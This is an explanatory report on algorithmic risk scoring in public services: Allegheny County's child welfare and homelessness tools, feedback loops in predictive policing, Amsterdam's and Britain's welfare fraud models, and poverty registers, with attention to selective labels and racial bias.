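Allegheny County begins the defence of its screening tool with the decisions staff made without it. Before August 2016, staff had to search the same databases by hand and decide for themselves how much each record mattered. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports an analysis of that period in which staff closed 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases without an investigation and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. If the analysts used the model's own score to define high and low risk, these figures show that staff disagreed with the model, but not which was right.

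If jail records were removed from the model, screeners could still see them on their computers. One screener might ignore a parent's old conviction while another treats it as decisive, and nobody outside the office would know. A model gives the conviction the same weight each time, and auditors can find out what that weight is, as they did here.

The county also commissioned an ethical review before it introduced the tool. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social work at Berkeley, approved the tool, mainly because they considered it more accurate than the alternatives. They argued that failing to use the most accurate method available would raise ethical problems. Their argument depends on what the tool predicts, because accurately predicting removals helps to protect children only if officials have usually removed the right ones. The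 reviewers also acknowledged that people whose records are in the warehouse may have no way to opt out.

Rittenhouse (2026) is some of the strongest evidence in the county's favor. The study compares decisions before and after the tool arrived and finds that the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in how often staff investigated and how often officials removed children from home. The study made a different comparison from the audit, whose findings it seems to contradict. The auditors asked whom the tool would flag, whereas Rittenhouse compared the decisions of staff who had the tool with those of staff who did not.

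### What staff did with wrong scores

Staff do not have to accept most of the tool's recommendations, so its effect depends on when they disagree with it. A technical fault let researchers study this. During the tool's first months, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the model treated some families with a history as if they had none. Staff therefore saw some scores that were too low and, because of other errors, some that were too high.

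De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports in both periods, but after the tool arrived they chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones.

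Staff did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, even though closing one required a supervisor's approval, and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest.

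The visits suggest that these were good decisions. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families it investigated in that range. This is not an independent test of need, because the agency itself decides who receives services. Still, the investigators had met the families, and it is reassuring that they tended to agree with the screeners.

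De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff coped so well. They could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff have always worked with a score, so these results may not apply to them. Staff corrected some mistakes, but 57 per cent of the families with a false mandatory mark were still investigated, and some of them would not have been without the mark.

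In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that Allegheny's staff investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than if they had always followed the tool. A 2022 GroupLens summary with the same title, by some of the same researchers, describes a worker who thought that a prison sentence from ten years earlier had no bearing on a family's present situation and looked through criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse.

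Staff seem to have reduced the racial gap in the tool's recommendations, while Rittenhouse found that the tool reduced the gap in staff decisions. Both can be true if staff and the tool together produce a smaller gap than either would alone. For example, the gap in investigations might be 12 points if staff worked alone, 15 if they always followed the tool, and 8 if they used it but sometimes overruled it. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on racial differences in either direction, so the size of any improvement remains uncertain.

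Workers elsewhere have similar doubts about old records. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to fit the score, although they did not object in principle to using scores.

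### A randomised trial in Colorado

These studies compare different periods or different cases, so something other than the tool may have caused the differences. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided this problem with a field experiment in another large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned families to two groups. When a team of social workers discussed a family, it could see scores from a tool like Allegheny's only if the family was in the first group. The trial included 4,681 children.

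Teams had about five members and met each weekday morning. They could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. The scores again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. The screen also gave the probability behind each score, 14 per cent for a 15 and 48 per cent for a 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

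Grimon and Mills needed a measure of harm that did not depend on decisions by child protection staff, so they used hospital records from the whole state. They counted six things associated with maltreatment, including injuries, urgent visits and exposure to drugs or alcohol, and combined them into a single index. The table shows the main results. In the last column, a p-value of 0.05 means that if the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large one time in twenty.

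| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent hospital visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

A standard deviation measures how much children differ from one another. Children whom officials removed during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations above that of other children, so the tool's average effect was about a ninth of that difference. The researchers registered the six hospital outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them or the test in the last row. The evidence for less harm is therefore encouraging but not overwhelming.

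The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. An analysis of their notes suggests they talked more about who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, the teams spent less effort piecing together a family's history and could focus more on the current allegation, which the model did not use.

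The trial detected no change in removals to foster care. Officials removed only 2 per cent of the children, and the researchers calculate that the trial had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 per cent change. The evidence about race is even weaker, because only 3.6 per cent of the children were Black. Teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with such scores when they did not have the tool, and this difference largely disappeared when they did. But that comparison is based on 170 Black children split into four groups, one of which may have had as few as 23.

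Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool, and the trial was part of a research programme that she helps lead. Random assignment and outside hospital records offer some protection against bias from this connection. A repeat of the trial by researchers with no link to the developers, in a county with more Black families, would still be valuable.

The result supports giving staff a summary of a family's past but does not show that the summary needs every record in Allegheny's warehouse. The Colorado model relied mostly on earlier contact with child welfare and excluded disability. It had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Allegheny's in an internal county report that Grimon and Mills cite. The two figures come from different populations, and the Colorado developers trained their model on far more cases, around 500,000. Even so, the comparison fits the auditors' finding that developers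 can remove some sensitive data from a model without making its predictions noticeably worse.

### The tool's current version and legal position

Allegheny County introduced the second version of its family screening tool in December 2018 and was using a third by 2023. According to the auditors, the third version includes diagnoses of mental health conditions that American disability law may cover. The county still uses the tool, but its current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives no version number, so it is unclear whether a fourth version has replaced the third.

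According to the description, the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Earlier documents described it as predicting removal from home. The county does not mention changing the outcome the model is trained to predict. If that outcome is still removal, the new wording implies that the model measures harm directly. Screeners may trust a score more when it is described as predicting "harm" rather than "removal by officials".

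Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022, and the US Justice Department began to examine whether it discriminated against families with disabilities, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) reported that the lawyer Robin Frank had filed one of the complaints for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Frank also filed or helped with similar claims for two other families, as ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports. It is not publicly clear whether the department reached a conclusion.

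A complaint of this kind is hard to prove. A family would have to find out its score, which the county does not share beyond call screening, and then show that a disability raised it. The family would need evidence like the auditors' matched pairs, but the auditors had the model's weights and thousands of records.

### Asking homeless people about their lives

An agency could avoid some of these problems by asking people about themselves instead of looking them up. American homelessness services have done this for years. The federal government requires the local services it funds to use an assessment tool, and the most common has been an interview called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). A higher score is supposed to mean that someone needs housing more urgently.

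Allegheny County used the interview until 2020, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024). It took about 45 minutes and included questions on drug use, risky behaviour and mental illness. Former clients told the county that it was long and intrusive and could bring back traumatic experiences. In 2018 the county's analysts found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

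People's answers in such an interview depend on more than their need. Karusala and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, interviewed policymakers and caseworkers who dealt with the VI-SPDAT and found mixed views of its accuracy. How much clients disclosed depended on how much they trusted the caseworker and valued their privacy. Scores also depended on how well staff prompted clients and allowed for their mood and mental state.

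Suppose two men both inject heroin and have both slept outside for a year. One has known his caseworker for months and answers every question truthfully. The other met his that morning and worries that the police will hear about the drugs, so he denies using any. The second man gets a lower score and waits longer for a home, because the assessment tool doesn't allow for people hiding their drug use out of fear.

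Clients who understand how the score works may also have a reason to exaggerate. County records remove most of this influence, because what a client says cannot add or erase a hospital stay. But Karusala and colleagues noted that these records have their own biases.

### Looking them up instead

In August 2020 the county replaced the interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which Vaithianathan also led. It uses the data warehouse to predict three events in the twelve months after an assessment:

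- a stay in jail
- a hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, paid for by Medicaid
- four or more emergency room visits, paid for by Medicaid

A separate model scores each of the three risks from 1 to 20. The software groups the scores into bands, adds them up and converts the total into a final score from 1 to 10.

These outcomes have the same weakness as the features. All three leave public records, and two of them count only when a public insurer pays. A man who avoids hospitals and has never been to jail can be in great danger on the street without experiencing any of them.

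The county kept a short survey for people it recognised would have too little data for a reliable score. The survey uses the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the outcomes. Staff must offer it if a client's identification number has existed for less than 90 days, if the client has recently moved to the county or has not lived there consistently, or if the client is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. The client then keeps the higher of the survey score and the score based on existing data.

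Cheng, Drayton and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the change. Staff gave the survey to 24.5 per cent of white clients and 11.8 per cent of Black clients, mainly because white clients had less data on file. White clients averaged 0.82 on a data quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for Black clients. Staff more often noted that white clients had not lived in the county consistently or had used few services there.

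In this case, people with more data had fewer chances at a high score. If two scores were unrelated and each was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, a client with one score would average 5.5, while a client who kept the higher of two would average 7.15. In the county's data, the survey and model scores were almost unrelated among people who had both. Keeping the higher score makes sense for a newcomer whose troubles happened in another state, because the model will probably underestimate them. But a long-standing resident may also have troubles that no agency has recorded, and usually doesn't get the survey.

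### What happened to the racial gap

The old interview gave white clients higher scores on average, 8.4 out of 16 compared with 7.5 for Black clients. The new model reversed this, giving Black clients an average of 7.1 out of 10 and white clients 6.6. The gap in services did not shrink, even though staff also began to follow the new scores closely.

| Share of clients who entered a housing programme | Black clients | White clients | Gap |
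|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points |
| After the change | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |

When a client enters a programme, a provider has enrolled them and can begin to help, but they may not have moved into a home. Black and white clients were both more likely to enter a programme after the change, but white clients remained more likely to do so than Black clients. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues found similar rates for both races among people whose place in the queue depended on the model's score. But among those who took the survey, 30.0 per cent of white clients entered a programme, compared with 15.4 per cent of Black clients.

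The survey may not have caused the racial gap. Housing programmes also have eligibility rules, which can favour people who have been homeless for a long time or have a disability. More white clients met both conditions, while more Black clients were veterans, which can also help. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the racial gap among people who took the survey was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated gap had not clearly shrunk. The estimate had become less certain because there were only 399 surveys.

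The change also came during the pandemic, when the county was altering its programmes to get more people off the streets, so a comparison of the two periods can't isolate the effect of the new tool. The researchers disclose that Vaithianathan is one of them and that they had all previously evaluated the county's tools. The county could comment on the paper before publication but could not block it. These connections are less likely to have influenced the main finding because it is not favourable to the tool.

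The county could test whether the survey or the model identifies need better by using both on a random sample of clients, including those with long files. It would then have to follow them for a year and ask how they were doing, because its own records would again contain the most information about people who had used its services.

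## Do enforcement records show behaviour or official attention?

A benefits office can list the claimants it has caught understating their income, but not those who did so and were never checked. Police records have the same gap, because officers record the drugs they find when they search a car but have no record of drugs in cars that nobody stops. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which officials know the outcome only for the cases they chose to examine.

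Developers can either leave unexamined cases out of the training data or record them all as honest. Rotterdam left them out when it trained its fraud model only on people it had already investigated, and a model trained this way learns nothing about anyone else. Recording every unexamined person as honest favours people who escaped official attention.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

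In a hypothetical city, people commit 1,000 drug offences a month in each of two districts, Eastgate and Westgate. The police have 20 patrols, and each finds five offences a month wherever it works. Twelve patrols work in Eastgate and eight in Westgate, so the police record 60 offences in Eastgate and 40 in Westgate. A commander who sees only these figures will think Eastgate has 50 per cent more crime.

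If she divides next month's patrols in proportion to the records, Eastgate gets 12 and Westgate 8 again, and the old imbalance lasts for ever. The imbalance grows if she instead moves one patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime.

| Month | Patrols in Eastgate | Patrols in Westgate | Recorded in Eastgate | Recorded in Westgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 13 | 7 | 65 | 35 |
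| 3 | 14 | 6 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 9 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

This is a feedback loop, in which a prediction directs official attention and that attention produces the data for the next prediction. The commander has no reason to doubt her policy, because she finds more crime in Eastgate every time she sends another patrol there. By the ninth month, Westgate has no recorded drug crime, though it still has 1,000 offences.

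An analyst who knew where the patrols had been could calculate that both districts had five offences per patrol. This works only while Westgate still has patrols and the police record where they looked and found nothing.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested whether real software could behave like this commander. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of crime-prediction software. It borrows from the study of earthquakes and treats crimes like shocks that set off aftershocks:

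predicted rate in a place = usual rate there + sum of (a boost for each past crime, shrinking as the crime gets older)

To measure drug crime without relying on police data, the researchers applied the results of a 2011 national survey on drug use to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as Oakland, California. They estimated that drug use was similarly common across the city. But Oakland police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

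Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

That run contained no feedback loop, because the records stayed the same wherever the algorithm sent patrols. In another run, the researchers increased the number of crimes recorded in each targeted place by 20 per cent and fed the additions back into the software. The predicted gap between targeted places and the rest of the city then widened. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows that a loop can occur but not how strong it would be in a real city.

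The comparison also depends on where people break drug laws. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* states the assumption that they do so at home. If people who live in quiet suburbs buy drugs across town, police records are less distorted than the survey suggests.

PredPol objected on different grounds, telling Mic for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not predict drug crimes at all, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair defence of the product, but it also concedes the researchers' point about drug records. Other critics of the research said that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) answers that the Oakland data were crime reports too. The distinction matters little for drugs, since a drug crime report usually exists because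 an officer found something.

### Why the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn containing red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The researchers generously assumed that she finds crime at each district's true rate.

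When the two rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and on luck in the early draws, so the officer never learns that the districts are the same.

When the rates differ slightly, the result is worse. Take a crime rate of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and an urn in which 60 per cent of the balls belong to B. The chance that the next new ball also belongs to B is

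(0.60 × 0.11) / (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 62%

This is more than 60 per cent, so B's share tends to rise, as it does from any other mix. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

The proof concerns the very long run. A rough calculation suggests that, with ten balls of each colour at the start, B would reach 90 per cent only after several hundred billion recorded crimes. The loop works much faster if the districts differ more or if the software discards old records. In a simulation with Lum and Isaac's Oakland figures, the researchers gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols shifted to the district with more drug crime until it had all of them, although its fair share was 57 per cent.

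Researchers have proposed discarding a share of the crimes that officers discover in each area, based on how often the software sends them there. Suppose it sends officers to area A on 90 per cent of days and to area B on 10 per cent. The police would discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. If the two areas had equal crime rates, 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B would each shrink to 9. A police force could do this without seeing the software's code, by filtering the data it enters. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data this way, its predictions still fluctuated but stayed close to the correct ratio of crime between areas.

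The correction accounts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers in district A search everyone they meet and officers in district B search hardly anyone, officers in A will still discover more crime per visit, even if both districts have the same amount of crime.

### What residents' reports change

Police learn of most burglaries from victims' calls, regardless of where officers patrol. Defenders of predictive policing can therefore argue that the feedback loop between patrols and crime records is weak for the crimes the software is meant to predict.

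If residents of the invented city report 50 crimes a month in each district, and the commander shares out patrols in proportion to all records, the first month's totals are 110 and 90. Eastgate then gets 11 patrols instead of 12. The next month's totals are 105 and 95. The gap halves every month and soon becomes negligible.

If the true rates differ, part of the error remains. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for a district's final share. With their Oakland rates and equal weight on discovered and reported crimes, the district that should get 57 per cent gets 60. That error is modest and far from runaway feedback, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at the true rate. The researchers' simulation of PredPol itself seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

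So the objection works well for burglary and car theft but poorly for drugs. It also concerns only the feedback loop, not the accuracy of the records. Lum and Isaac point out that people who distrust the police call them less, which leaves some neighbourhoods with too few records even if patrols have no influence.

### A field test, and what became of the software

In experiments in Los Angeles, officers patrolled using maps drawn by PredPol's software on some days and by human analysts on others. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests either way.

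The experiment provides evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It doesn't show that either map was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records. It also couldn't isolate a feedback loop. An arrest on a software day went into the same database that the analysts used the next day, so any loop would have affected both maps.

In a 2014 survey cited in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38 per cent of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to adopt it within two to five years. Oakland turned the technology down. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use it, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and patrol-planning software, took on some of Geolitica's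 staff and technology.

Since February 2025, European Union law has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover maps that predict where crime will happen. The British government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030, so what data such maps are built from is still a practical question in 2026.

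### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Welfare investigators can produce the same kind of loop, since they find most overpayments by checking claims that somebody already suspected. In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would decide which new welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice themselves, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

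The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the people in this data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

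Amsterdam then had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original version that allow several answers.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

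Dutch applicants fared worse when the model was judged by the share of its flags that were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every other measure. The city chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The first measure counts only the model's flags, but the other three rely on investigators' verdicts. The figures imply that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. That difference could reflect what applicants did, how investigators judged them, or whom caseworkers had picked out.

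### Bias in one direction, then in the other

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 per cent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

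Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite tendency, and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

Selective labels could explain why a model trained on the caseworkers' cases differed from the caseworkers. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, each group submits 50 faulty applications. Caseworkers send 100 Dutch applicants to investigators, many on weak grounds, and 40 (40 per cent) turn out to have a problem. They send only 60 foreign applicants, on stronger grounds, and 36 (60 per cent) have a problem. A model trained on these 160 people will learn that traits common among foreigners are a warning sign, although both groups submit faulty applications at the same rate. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but it would fit the difference between the model and the caseworkers.

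To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted, so that Western and non-Western nationalities appeared faulty equally often. In the invented example, they would count each faulty foreign application as 0.79 of a case and each faulty Dutch one as 1.19, and adjust the sound applications in the opposite direction, until both groups appeared faulty 47.5 per cent of the time. The true rates are equal in this example. If they were not, the same procedure would introduce an error that nobody could detect from the investigation records.

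The gap between nationalities nearly vanished, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, had already told the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city still ran a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of public algorithms, dates it from April to July.

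The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, a gap that the reweighting had widened and the city had not tested for.

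The model probably flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but it may be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

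The project's manager wanted another year of testing. But the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Stopping the pilot was reasonable because a wrong flag could harm an applicant. It also returned the decision to caseworkers with a known bias in the same direction as the pilot's. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. The register entry for Smart Check lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

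### A British model that stayed in use

Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for new claimants to live on until their first payment. A member of staff reviews each request the model rates as high risk and approves or refuses it.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people from different groups and how often staff then refused the referred requests. A value of 2 in the table would mean that this happened twice as often as in the comparison group.

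| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people over 65 at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. DWP considers it a good sign when both figures for a group are above 1 or both are below, because it takes this to mean referrals follow the real pattern of fraud. By that standard the model failed for older claimants and for non-UK nationals. The department promised to retrain it but still saw "minimal concerns of discrimination".

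The most troubling figures are for people aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred 2.8 times as often. Staff refused a smaller share of those referred, so the share of this group who faced a needless check was more than 2.8 times as high. For non-UK nationals, refusals and needless checks were both more than twice as common. The refusal rate covers only people the model picked out and doesn't measure fraud among the rest, so it doesn't show that non-UK nationals commit twice as much fraud.

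DWP could not test whether the model discriminated by race, sex or disability, because claimants may skip the questions about these. Fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model referred had answered them, and 70 per cent was the department's minimum. Amnesty International, quoted in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), objected that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

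In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), states that DWP had shown the IMA classified information and assured it that nationality was not a risk factor. Amsterdam's model did not use nationality either, so this is less reassuring than it sounds.

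The model's direct savings are small. DWP told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. The department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost but got no clear answer. DWP sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

### What the department told Parliament

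In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The Department for Work and Pensions replied that it did not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

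The reply can be reconciled with the advances model, because that model refers requests for an advance rather than whole claims, and sends them to staff for review rather than to fraud investigators. But the department had published figures by age only fifteen months earlier, and an MP who relied on the reply would not learn that a model was selecting people for checks.

The next month, DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior official, told MPs about a live test of a model for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* says these reviews check that a claimant is getting the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says AI only helps to select cases and staff make all the decisions, but that researchers warn some claimants could be disadvantaged.

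Having staff make the final decision protects an honest claimant from losing money because of a score. The labels are still selective, though, because staff can find errors only in the claims they open. If the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trains later versions of the model on reviews that earlier versions selected, it will create the same feedback loop as a police commander who assigns patrols using records from earlier patrols.

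### What random checks reveal

The obvious remedy is to check some people at random. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, its model selects 500, and staff find errors in 150 of them. The records now show errors only in claims the model selected. Staff then check 500 of the remaining 9,500 at random and find errors in 10. This 2 per cent rate implies about 190 errors among the claims the model did not select, more than the 150 found among those it did. The ten files also give the developers their first examples of errors the model misses.

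DWP already does something like this. It mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests for advances with high-risk ones, and does not tell staff which are which or that a model was involved, so a score cannot influence their judgement. Measured this way, the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection. However, the fairness analysis counted refusals only among high-risk requests. With enough low-risk cases, the department could start to test whether fraud really is more common among the groups that the model refers most.

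It has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of its letter. This helps explain why its estimate of fraud in advances in 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million.

### What they cost

Errors are rare, so random checks need large samples. If 3 per cent of claims are wrong, 1,000 checks will find about 30 errors and show that the true rate probably lies between 2 and 4 per cent. The other 970 people will have gone through a check even though their claims were correct. A group that makes up a twentieth of claimants will supply about 50 of the 1,000 people and perhaps one or two errors, too few to compare its error rate with that of other groups. The office can sample more people from small groups, but that means more checks on minorities it may already be investigating too much.

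The burden of random checks depends on the type of check. DWP's reviews typically delay an approved advance by one day, which seems a small burden to impose on a random sample to find out whether the model works. A home visit is much more intrusive. Until 2007 Amsterdam treated every applicant as a suspect and visited them all at home, which avoided the problem of selective labels.

Police could also send some patrols to places chosen at random. In the urn model, an officer who always patrols at random learns the true rates. But real officers would spend many hours of random patrol in places where little happens, and would still see only the crimes that take place in the street.

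### Who decides what an error is

Random selection changes which files investigators open, but not how they judge them. For example, 50 in every 1,000 applicants might forget to declare a small savings account, among both Dutch and foreign applicants. If investigators put 20 of the 50 Dutch cases down to forgetfulness but treat all 50 foreign cases as suspicious, a random sample will show 3 per cent of Dutch applicants and 5 per cent of foreign applicants as suspicious. A larger sample will not correct this bias. To detect it, the office would need other investigators to judge the same files with names and nationalities removed.

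DWP's fairness analysis counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refused the claim. Some refusals will be mistakes, and a claimant who needs money that week may not have time to challenge the decision.

The same difficulty affects the department's national figures, which come from detailed checks on a random sample of claims. Universal Credit overpayments were an estimated 8.5 per cent of spending in the year to spring 2026, down from a peak of 14.7 per cent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Fraud and Error Estimates and Unfulfilled Eligibility in the Benefit System* (2026). DWP has counted some cases in these figures as fraud because the claimant did not provide evidence or complete the review. Some of those claimants were surely hiding something, but others may have been ill, or may have moved and never seen the letter.

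The department also defines mistakes differently depending on who loses money. If a claimant fails to report a change that would have lowered her benefit, DWP records an overpayment. If the unreported change would have raised her benefit, DWP has since 2024 recorded "unfulfilled eligibility", which it does not count as an underpayment.

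## How do poverty registers turn a household into a score, and whom do they miss?

Britain's benefits office can check a claim against payroll records, but only about a quarter of Peru's workers have formal jobs, so the Peruvian government has no wage records for most families. Governments in this position often estimate how poor a household is with a formula based on things a visitor can see, such as the floor, the walls and the number of people who share a room. Economists call this formula a proxy means test. A poverty register, or social registry, is the database of households that officials have scored.

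### From a survey to a cut-off

Statisticians begin with a sample of households and measure everything each one consumes. Javier Paulini, who ran Peru's targeting system, told a committee of Congress in December 2024 that interviewers for the national household survey spend about three hours with a family and may have to return two or three times. He said that no country could do this for every household on a register (Congreso de la República, transcript of the *Comisión Especial Multipartidaria de Monitoreo, Fiscalización y Control del Programa Hambre Cero*, 2024).

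The statisticians therefore run a regression on the sample to set the weights in this formula:

consumption per person = starting value + sum of (weight × visible trait) + error

Poverty registers use measured consumption as a label that stands in for poverty. For households outside the sample where consumption was measured, staff record only traits. Software adds up the weights assigned to those traits, and households that score below a cut-off qualify for help.

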